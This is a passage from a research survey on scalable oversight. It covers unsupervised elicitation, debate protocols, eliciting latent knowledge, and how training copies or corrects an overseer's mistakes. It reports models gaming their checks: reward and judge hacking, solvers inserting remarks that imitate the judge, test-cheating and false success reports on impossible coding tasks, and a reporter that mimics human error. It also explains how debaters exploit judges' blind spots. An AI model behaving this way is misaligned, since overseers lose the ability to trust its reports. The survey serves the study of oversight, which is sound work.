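Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let the model label a whole dataset and look for the set of labels that makes the most sense to it. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), works as follows:

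1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one. Show the model all the other labels and give this example the label that the model finds most likely.
3. Fix any contradictions. Two different answers to one math problem can't both be right, so if both have the label "true", choose the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
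4. Keep the change if it raises the score of the whole set. If it lowers the score, usually discard it, and do so more and more often as the search goes on. Then go back to step 2.

The score of a set of labels is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest, which suggests that they all follow one idea. Labeling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to guess, and the second term helps to prevent that. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels. Since the prompt asks whether a claim is true, its wording helps to settle which label means what. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy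 fell only moderately.

The table shows the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels, models trained on outside labels, and CCS probes. For CCS, the researchers used correct labels to choose the best layer and direction.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math word problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (questions about common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
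| Which of two chatbot responses is better? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The outside labels are correct ones except in the third row, where each comes from a single person.

Wen and colleagues chose the last task because models are much better at it than people. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs, and prompting a model with their labels gave much worse results than ICM. But the annotators did better than chance, so the task as a whole isn't a hard slice. ICM beat a weak overseer here, but we can't infer from this how it would do against a misleading one.

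Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems. They counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because it can bring out a concept only if the model already associates it with the task. ICM also can't correct the model's own mistakes. Labels with the same accuracy but random errors gave worse results than ICM's labels, probably because ICM's errors fit the model's own understanding of the task.

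Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. The reward models differed more than the assistants did. On two difficult test sets, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time, while most of the others, whether or not they were trained on human labels, did little better than chance.

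### Simpler methods do almost as well

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods get nearly the same results. On the chatbot responses, a prompt with one randomly labeled example scored within a percentage point of a prompt with correctly labeled ones. On the math problems, random labels reached about 61% and correct ones about 68%, and using the model's own answers as examples closed much of that gap. These models apparently needed little more than a hint about the task, so the benchmarks are a weak test of elicitation.

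ICM's score may be too high on the misconception questions, which might seem like hard cases because people often get them wrong. To enforce consistency, the researchers used information about which answers to a question had the same correct label. If a model can identify one answer in such a group as false, it can infer the labels of the others without any other information about them.

Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM's results with the published code and the same settings. On the chatbot responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search finished. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but knowing when to stop would have required correct labels. Using more than ten times as many correct labels also added about ten percentage points, while the less compute-intensive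 unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

### Three conditions that real tasks often have

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature, about half the claims are true and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on them. The unsupervised methods included CCS and a prompting method that feeds the model's answers back to it. The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

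The first challenge introduced a feature more prominent than truth. Each math problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods dropped by more than ten percentage points. Most dropped by less than five points when one solution had extra punctuation instead, and by less than two with a change of tense.

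The drop in overall accuracy understates the loss, because the professor was right half the time. Suppose a method's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. If it is right at least 75% of the time when the professor is right, it can be right at most 55% of the time when the professor is wrong. A widely shared mistake might mislead these methods in the same way, and on a set of hard cases it would favor the wrong answer most of the time.

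The researchers got this result without adding a misleading feature. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, all but one method gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. In both cases, the researchers clearly stated in the prompts which judgment to make.

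The second challenge was unbalanced data. If every solution in the data is correct, every "yes" is true and every "no" is false, so subtracting the averages in CCS should remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the words. CCS did get much worse on such data. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but CCS did at least as well there as on balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

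A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Each method's score was how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. The probe trained only on comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter model.

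The third challenge was to recognize questions with no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, on which a good method should be unsure. They measured what share of the spread in a method's scores came from the math. The share is 50% if the method is equally confident about both and close to 100% if it is confident only about math. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. In a shorter account of the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that the prompting method ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

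### Two possible remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained a probe with the CCS loss on hard questions plus an ordinary loss on labeled easy ones. The easy labels might rule out features such as political leaning, while the hard questions keep the probe relevant to the real task. Second, they combined the scores of 128 or 256 different probes, hoping that at least one tracked the truth. They weighted each probe by either its agreement with the others or its accuracy on easy questions.

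Neither remedy worked reliably. On the politicians' statements, only some of the combined probes followed the facts more than the politics, and they didn't help with the online comments. When the training data had almost no malicious examples, none of the methods that mixed in the CCS loss scored above 0.75, so mixing removed the easy-to-hard probe's advantage. Weighting probes by agreement has the same weakness as a majority vote, because probes that find the same wrong feature will agree.

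The tests leave out some promising methods. Canavan and colleagues didn't try ICM itself, any method that fine-tunes the model, or the confidence term from weak-to-strong training. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

### Failures that nobody can see

A developer who has no correct labels for a slice can't measure accuracy there, and so can't tell whether one of these methods has found the truth. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, where a method that doesn't work might go undetected until it failed catastrophically. Even they used correct labels in their experiments to choose which end of a probe's direction meant "true". Easy-to-hard training has the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues note that developers wouldn't need to check the hard task if they could predict how training on an easier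 one carries over, but confirming such a prediction requires better ways to evaluate the hard task.

Defenders can reply that training on the overseer's labels is no safer. Failures on the hard cases are just as invisible, and the labels favor the wrong system. Leaving them out at least removes that pressure, and developers could then test the result with a few trusted labels. Wen and colleagues would still have people write the principles that a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

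A commenter on Shrivastava and colleagues' post argues that a partial solution could also be valuable. If a method solved 90% of the problem on demanding tests, including tests built by other people, and didn't seem to exploit differences between the tests and reality, the commenter would be "pretty excited" to use it wherever 90% is enough. None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested comes close to that standard on all three of their challenges.

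## The view that overseers can be helped to judge correctly

Supporters of a fifth view would rather help overseers judge hard cases correctly before training on their verdicts than leave those cases unlabelled. Suppose that help raised the reviewers' accuracy on the subtle code-review questions from 30% to 60%. Ordinary training could then average away the remaining errors, provided that they varied from review to review. However, the help has to come from AI models, which may produce arguments for a wrong answer.

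### From critiques to debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from tasks that people can't do but can still judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip. If an answer has a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, a second model can write a critique that points it out. But the critique may have a subtle flaw of its own, so somebody has to criticize the critique, and so on. Debate is where this leads:

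1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each model better at winning.

After training, a developer can use the models' answers without running the debates. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that's true, honesty is the best strategy, and two well-trained models may give the same correct answer. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as something to test, and it may hold for only some questions.

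The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The judge has no opponent to reveal what the consultant left out. In most experiments the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the judge is in the same position as anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer.

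A critique doesn't automatically solve that problem. *When does debate help a weak judge* lists two things to check before relying on a critique: whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies the criticism instead of simply trusting the critic.

### How a hard question becomes an easy one

Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism by counting primes. Suppose a debater called Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the second number. Alice splits that range too, and claims two primes from 8 to 11. Bob challenges that, so she claims one prime in the pair 8 and 9, and finally has to say that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check her sums and notice that 9 is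 3 × 3. For a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough.

To state the general result, let $H(q,x,y)$ be 1 if the judge sides with Alice after question $q$, her argument $x$ and Bob's reply $y$. Alice can win a two-step debate if

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$$

which means that she has an argument that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters and enough turns, a judge who can do only fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

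*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to code review. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model looks for bugs and claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step and replies that the value is right. The second model disputes one step, a call to a library, and claims that the library doesn't behave that way. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. Now the judge only has to look up which version is installed, which even a reviewer who would have passed the whole change because it looked tidy can probably do.

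### Where systematic error enters

Debate helps an overseer who misjudges the whole program but gets the small questions right. If the overseer also misjudges small questions, debate can make things worse. Suppose a correct program rests on 50 small facts, and reviewers reliably get one of them wrong. A random spot check would pick that fact 2% of the time, but a critic who has learned to win will pick it every time, so reviewers will always reject the correct program.

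Irving and colleagues raised a version of this worry in 2018. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's refutation may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' ability limits what debate can achieve, and that experiments are needed to find out whether people are above it. If people aren't, developers might train judges, give more weight to better judges, or learn which questions not to ask them.

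Most later theorems assume the problem doesn't arise. Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate define correct answers by human judgments. Their own model, in which one person checks one AI's claim in small steps, allows for mistakes but requires a known limit on how often each check passes a false claim, whatever the AI answers. If reviewers always pass a certain kind of falsehood, that limit is 100% and the check is worthless. Adding checks also makes reviewers more likely to reject true claims. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim has only about a 36% chance of passing 20 checks.

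### A debate that tolerates some wrong answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a protocol that works even if people get some small questions wrong. It starts from a procedure that would reach a safe answer by asking a person a vast number of small questions. There are too many questions to run the procedure in full, so debate serves as a shortcut. The person is an oracle, meaning a source of answers that may be wrong. To get around systematic errors, the procedure would have to reach its conclusion through different questions.

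Irving assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of small questions, and that nobody knows which ones. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the one in the noisy-label bounds.) The fraction is relative to some distribution of questions, $\mu$. Alice argues that a statement is true, Bob argues against her, and the debate gets an extra rule:

1. Bob chooses which small questions to reject. They may make up at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the questions drawn from $\mu$.
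2. Alice and Bob debate as usual, until they reach small questions for the oracle.
3. If Bob has rejected a question, he may replace the oracle's answer with any answer he likes. Otherwise the oracle's answer stands.

If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if she has an argument that is robust to an $\epsilon$-fraction of errors.

Letting a debater overwrite the judge's answers protects against the judge's mistakes. If Alice's statement is false and her case depends on human errors, Bob can replace exactly those wrong answers with the right ones, because the errors fit within his allowance. But a dishonest Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so Alice needs some margin even when she is right.

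For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely small questions and $\epsilon$ is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. Alice wants to show that a program works. If her argument is a chain of 20 necessary steps, Bob can break it with one overwrite. If it rests on 41 separate pieces of evidence and needs only a majority of them, it survives even if people misjudge ten and Bob overwrites ten more, because the remaining 21 are a majority. Alice will lose if the program is correct but has only a fragile argument. This mistake is safer than accepting a broken program, but it could make the protocol useless for subtle code if most good arguments about such code are chains.

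Bob can't write out his decision on every possible question, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of him, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a small question comes up, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject it, then resets him so he can't adapt his decisions to the debate. Sampling questions from $\mu$ shows whether he rejects too many. Cliff would have to think through a lot in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to spread that work over the debate. It is also unclear how much of the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

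### Known errors and steered questions

The allowance $\epsilon$ is for errors that developers don't know how to locate. Irving hopes that they can deal with known errors by other means. For example, if they know that reviewers misread a certain library's documentation, they can have a specialist answer questions about that library, and Bob's allowance doesn't need to cover those errors.

The errors on a hard slice may not be of the known kind, even though the slice is recognizable. A developer may know that reviewers misjudge a certain type of program but not know which small questions about it mislead them.

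A further problem is that $\mu$ could describe either the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters put to them. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of normal questions. Debaters who have learned to win might ask almost nothing except questions from that 1%, and the judge would then nearly always be wrong even though the assumption about normal questions still held. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make errors that don't resemble human ones, which is another reason to doubt that a reviewer's record on ordinary code is a good guide to how accurately they would judge these debates.

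Developers can watch trained debaters to find out what they ask, so they can measure $\epsilon$ against those questions instead. They would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of these questions correctly, and the questions may be very strange.

### Wei Dai's objections

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised two objections in the comments on Irving's post. The first is that nobody can measure $\epsilon$. The post asks for experimentally verifiable assumptions about people, but for many of the relevant questions there are no correct answers to compare with the human ones.

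Irving gave two replies. First, developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with plenty of time, and comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about $\epsilon$. This also requires knowing $\mu$, which is hard. Second, developers could raise $\epsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted this "isn't amazing".

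The first reply works only for mistakes that experts don't share, because a shared misconception would go unnoticed. The second finds the largest allowance for error that developers can tolerate, but it gives no evidence that people's real error rate is below that limit.

Wei Dai's second objection is an analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do for every program. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and $\mu$ gives all programs equal weight. Bob can then reject every question that bears on this program, because together they are a tiny fraction of all questions. Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

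The objection assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after he sees the question under debate. Wei Dai asked whether this was right, but Irving's reply dealt only with how to set $\epsilon$. In the version with Cliff, the question comes before the snapshot, so the assumption seems correct.

An obvious response is to measure $\epsilon$ only over the questions that could come up in the debate at hand. If 200 small questions bear on a program, an allowance of 1% then lets Bob overwrite two of them rather than all 200. But people must then be right on 99% of the small questions about every program, even the most misleading. The assumption is easy to believe for a broad $\mu$, but that leaves Bob too powerful. If $\mu$ is narrow enough to limit him, the assumption may fail on exactly the programs that form the hard slice. Irving's protocol doesn't remove this tension, which looks like its most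 serious difficulty.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can sometimes win even if the judge never makes a mistake. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020, the dishonest debater, Alice, breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of checking whether a large number is prime. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that a number that fails this test is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that each range contains none. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these statements is false, but to show which, he would have to find a factor, which may be practically impossible. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true statement and lose.

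The original proposal avoided this by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation. But the debaters must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every part works.

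In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that his estimate is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how wrong he was, and human judgment settles the last bet. Suppose she has hidden one flaw among ten subclaims and can't find it herself. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point, so obfuscation earns her almost nothing.

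Bob can also give low probabilities to the parts of a correct argument, so the argument has to be stable. It has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $t$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho t$ of changing. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are. A chain of 20 necessary steps has $\rho = 20$. (The definition dates from July 2026, when a revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem.)

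Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win with a stable argument if she can answer all of its subclaims. They also proved that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low, even if her argument is unstable, without needing much more computing power than she has. These guarantees may be weak in practice. Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of depth $d$, or 1/256 with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$. Each additional subclaim per round multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by more than eight.

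None of this corrects the judge. If people reliably misjudge the last subclaim, Bob will lose the bet by giving the true probability, so training will teach him to predict their mistake instead.

### Juries with different blind spots

Another approach is to replace the single judge with several who make different mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument for this by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026). Debaters can win dishonestly by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, which Voudouris and colleagues call judge hacking. They argue that a diverse jury could limit this, because an argument that exploits one juror's bias may fail on the others. A majority vote doesn't help if the jurors share the bias.

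Diversity matters more here than in ordinary voting because debaters can search for the jury's weak points. Suppose there are a million small questions and each of eleven jurors misjudges 10% of them. If they all misjudge the same ones, a debater has 100,000 questions to exploit. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong on only about 300. But a debater who can steer the debate to one of those 300 still wins, so Voudouris and colleagues think juries must withstand the worst claim debaters could reach, not just do well on average.

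Real jurors will fall somewhere between these cases. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a larger panel helps. If any two judges' errors have correlation $r$, the variance of the combined error for $K$ judges, relative to a single judge, is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges is no better by this measure than two independent ones.

Better ways of combining jurors' scores can help when only a few jurors are badly wrong. *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that one corrupted judge can shift an ordinary average without limit, and proposes a robust average that tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. But this average offers no protection on a small question where more than half of the jurors share a mistake, and debaters have a reason to find such questions. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how to weigh jurors' confidence, whether jurors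 should discuss the case first, and whether juries should mix people and AI models. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, also lists confidence, discussion and AI assistance as topics to study.

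## Does training copy the overseer's mistakes or correct them?

Even a well-chosen jury makes some mistakes, and training presents them to the model as correct answers. Noisy-label theorists expect the model to learn these mistakes if they follow a pattern. Supporters of weak-to-strong training expect the model's own knowledge to correct many of them. Each view has some experimental support, and the results seem to depend largely on how easily the model can predict the overseer's answers.

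### Two rules that fit the same labels

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault with cameras and machinery. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with a camera and produce a video that looks just as good. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions like "is the diamond still there?"

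People can answer reliably only in simple cases, where they can tell what happened. Two quite different reporters would do well on those cases. The direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two agree wherever people are right. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, only the direct translator reports it.

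If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them perfectly. Any systematic mistake favors the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake. In the code-review example, a system that always gives the true answer matches 885 of the 1,000 labels. Suppose reviewers always get the same 30 subtle questions right and the other 70 wrong. A system that predicts their verdicts can then match 955 labels, including all 100 subtle ones and 855 of the routine ones (it can't predict the scattered slips). If the hard cases are left unlabelled, the human simulator loses its advantage, but it still fits the labels as well as the direct translator does.

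Christiano and colleagues regard this tie as the more fundamental obstacle. They think developers have several promising ways to reduce or tolerate mistakes in the data. For example, training could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, or a second model could point out how a label might be wrong. But they reckon that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, training could tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. The reviewers in the example make 1,150 mistakes per 10,000.

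Better labels may not make training favor the direct translator either. A developer could ask trusted people to stage tampering that would fool an ordinary observer, then label it themselves. A reporter that simulates the ordinary observer would get those cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would fit the new labels as well as the direct translator does. It would fail only when the system used a trick no person could have thought of.

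Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail. Their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

The risk may grow as models improve, as Burns and colleagues also warn. A model that predicts the world well has to predict people too, and Christiano and colleagues note that the reporter could reuse that ability. But a more capable model also knows more right answers, so we can't tell from capability alone which of the two rules training will find.

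### Which errors students copy

Burns and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a student can predict its supervisor. They used a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family to turn each science exam question into a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal representation of the question. Each supervisor was a simple linear classifier that could use only some of those numbers. The student was a linear classifier that could use all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions with correct labels, then had them label another 13,000 for the student.

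The students did little better than their supervisors. They also agreed with the supervisors considerably more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 80 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 95, the student must have repeated at least 15 of the supervisor's 20 mistakes.

The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones, flipping enough of them at random to keep the overall accuracy the same. This time the students were much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of one linear supervisor. The students averaged out the random errors but kept the supervisor's predictable ones, so they ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels.

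A linear classifier has little ability to correct errors in its labels, so Burns and colleagues also tested different error patterns on full language models. They flipped correct labels until the error rate matched a weak supervisor's, choosing which labels to flip at random, by question length (longest or shortest), or by how confident a well-trained model was. The labels were equally accurate in each case, but the students' accuracy varied enormously. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a small model's natural errors, they often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest questions, and so followed a simple rule like "tidy code has no bugs", students learned the mistakes much faster.

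In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's opinion. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the same tasks without the added sentence. With the confidence term, which rewards a student for trusting its own answers, PGR was 0.046 instead of about 0.8. The students started with the same knowledge and trained on the same labels as before, so being able to predict the supervisor perfectly was enough to remove nearly all their improvement over it.

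Another result from Burns and colleagues favors the optimists. To their surprise, when the weak supervisors were ordinary ones, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit any pattern. Larger students may know more right answers, or a small model's mistakes may be harder for a large model to predict than human mistakes would be.

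### What a model still knows after learning wrong answers

A model that gives the overseer's wrong answers may still represent the right ones internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The training label was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice, but followed a systematic mistake if it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. To decide whether one sentence contradicts another, he just looks for words such as "not" and "never".

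The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations for Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts. The researchers also ran a harder test, closer to the situation of a developer who can check only easy cases. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best kind recovered 75% of the gap, scoring about 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

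A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's, so learning to answer wrongly had removed hardly any of the information about the truth. Finding that information without correct labels for Bob's prompts was less reliable. The best kind of probe recovered only 40% of the gap on science questions. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for consistent answers without using labels, recovered 54% on average when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when its training data included Bob's prompts. Bob's rule may have misled it, as other prominent features besides truth do.

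Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to recognize the models' normal activations, using Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95. A developer might therefore notice that a model has changed how it answers, even without knowing the right answers.

Training rewarded these models for correct answers whenever the prompt mentioned Alice, which gave them an unusual incentive to represent the truth. On a real hard slice, nobody can supply Alice's correct labels, and a model trained there only on the overseer's wrong labels might represent the truth less clearly. The results do suggest that a model's outputs are a poor guide to what it represents internally, but developers can benefit from that information only if they can read it reliably.

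### When training searches for mistakes

In supervised learning, the model trains on a fixed set of examples, including those the overseer got wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones the overseer approves, so it can find wrong answers nobody would have thought to include in a dataset.

Selection alone makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong answers, 50 with obvious errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 with subtle errors that they catch 10% of the time. Discarding the answers that reviewers reject removes half of the errors and leaves 5 obvious ones and 45 subtle ones. An equally good, independent second review would catch only 9 of those 50, or 18%.

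This mechanism leads Bowkis and colleagues to predict that AI-written safety research will contain errors that people tend to miss. Human researchers also want to convince their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimizes AI agents for approval more strongly. They add that AI agents may make mistakes unlike any that reviewers are used to, and may write so much that reviewers have to hurry. As early signs, they cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these figures are better evidence that models produce misleading work than that people can't detect it.

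The experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) is more direct evidence about people, because evaluators accepted many more wrong answers and programs after RLHF than before.

More recent work follows the same process with AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems. The reward came from a judge model that saw the problem and the trained model's solution but not the correct answer. In judge hacking, the trained model learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. Across 12 pairs of trained model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points during training. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. The table shows some of the changes over 150 training steps.

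| Judge | Trained model | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The accepted wrong answers could be quite ordinary. In one example, every step of a fluent solution was right except the final addition.

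When Wang instead trained both models with rewards for correct answers, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards had probably limited its accuracy. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter judge might have had nothing to do with judge hacking. But its accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges, which didn't happen with rewards for correct answers.

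When training began, none of these judges was wrong much more than half the time on either right or wrong answers. At the threshold Wang used, the OLMo judge in the table failed 20% of right answers and passed 43% of wrong ones. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, training favors right answers if those two rates sum to less than one, and here they summed to 0.63. But the theory treats both rates as fixed. In this case, the share of wrong answers the judge passed changed as the trained model changed its answers, and it reached 99% late in training. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge went from passing 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers to 47%. So reinforcement learning can start with an overseer who is mostly right and move the model toward the kinds of answer that overseer mostly gets wrong.

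In Zhang's programming experiment, by contrast, flawed tests did almost no harm. This may be because automated tests run the program, whereas a judge that only reads a solution responds mostly to how plausible it looks.

Within each model family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training. It is less clear whether a more capable student makes judge hacking worse. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the pair with the larger gap in ability between judge and student reached the halfway mark of judge hacking 3.5 times sooner. However, the judge was more capable than the student in both pairs, and only one of the 12 pairs had a judge smaller than the student, so the study provides little evidence about overseers that are much less capable than the systems they judge.

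### Training with a critic

A wrong answer is less likely to earn a reward if another model is rewarded for exposing it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve competition-style math problems and to criticize solutions. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that called its answer correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In the comparison runs, the judge saw only the solution.

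Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

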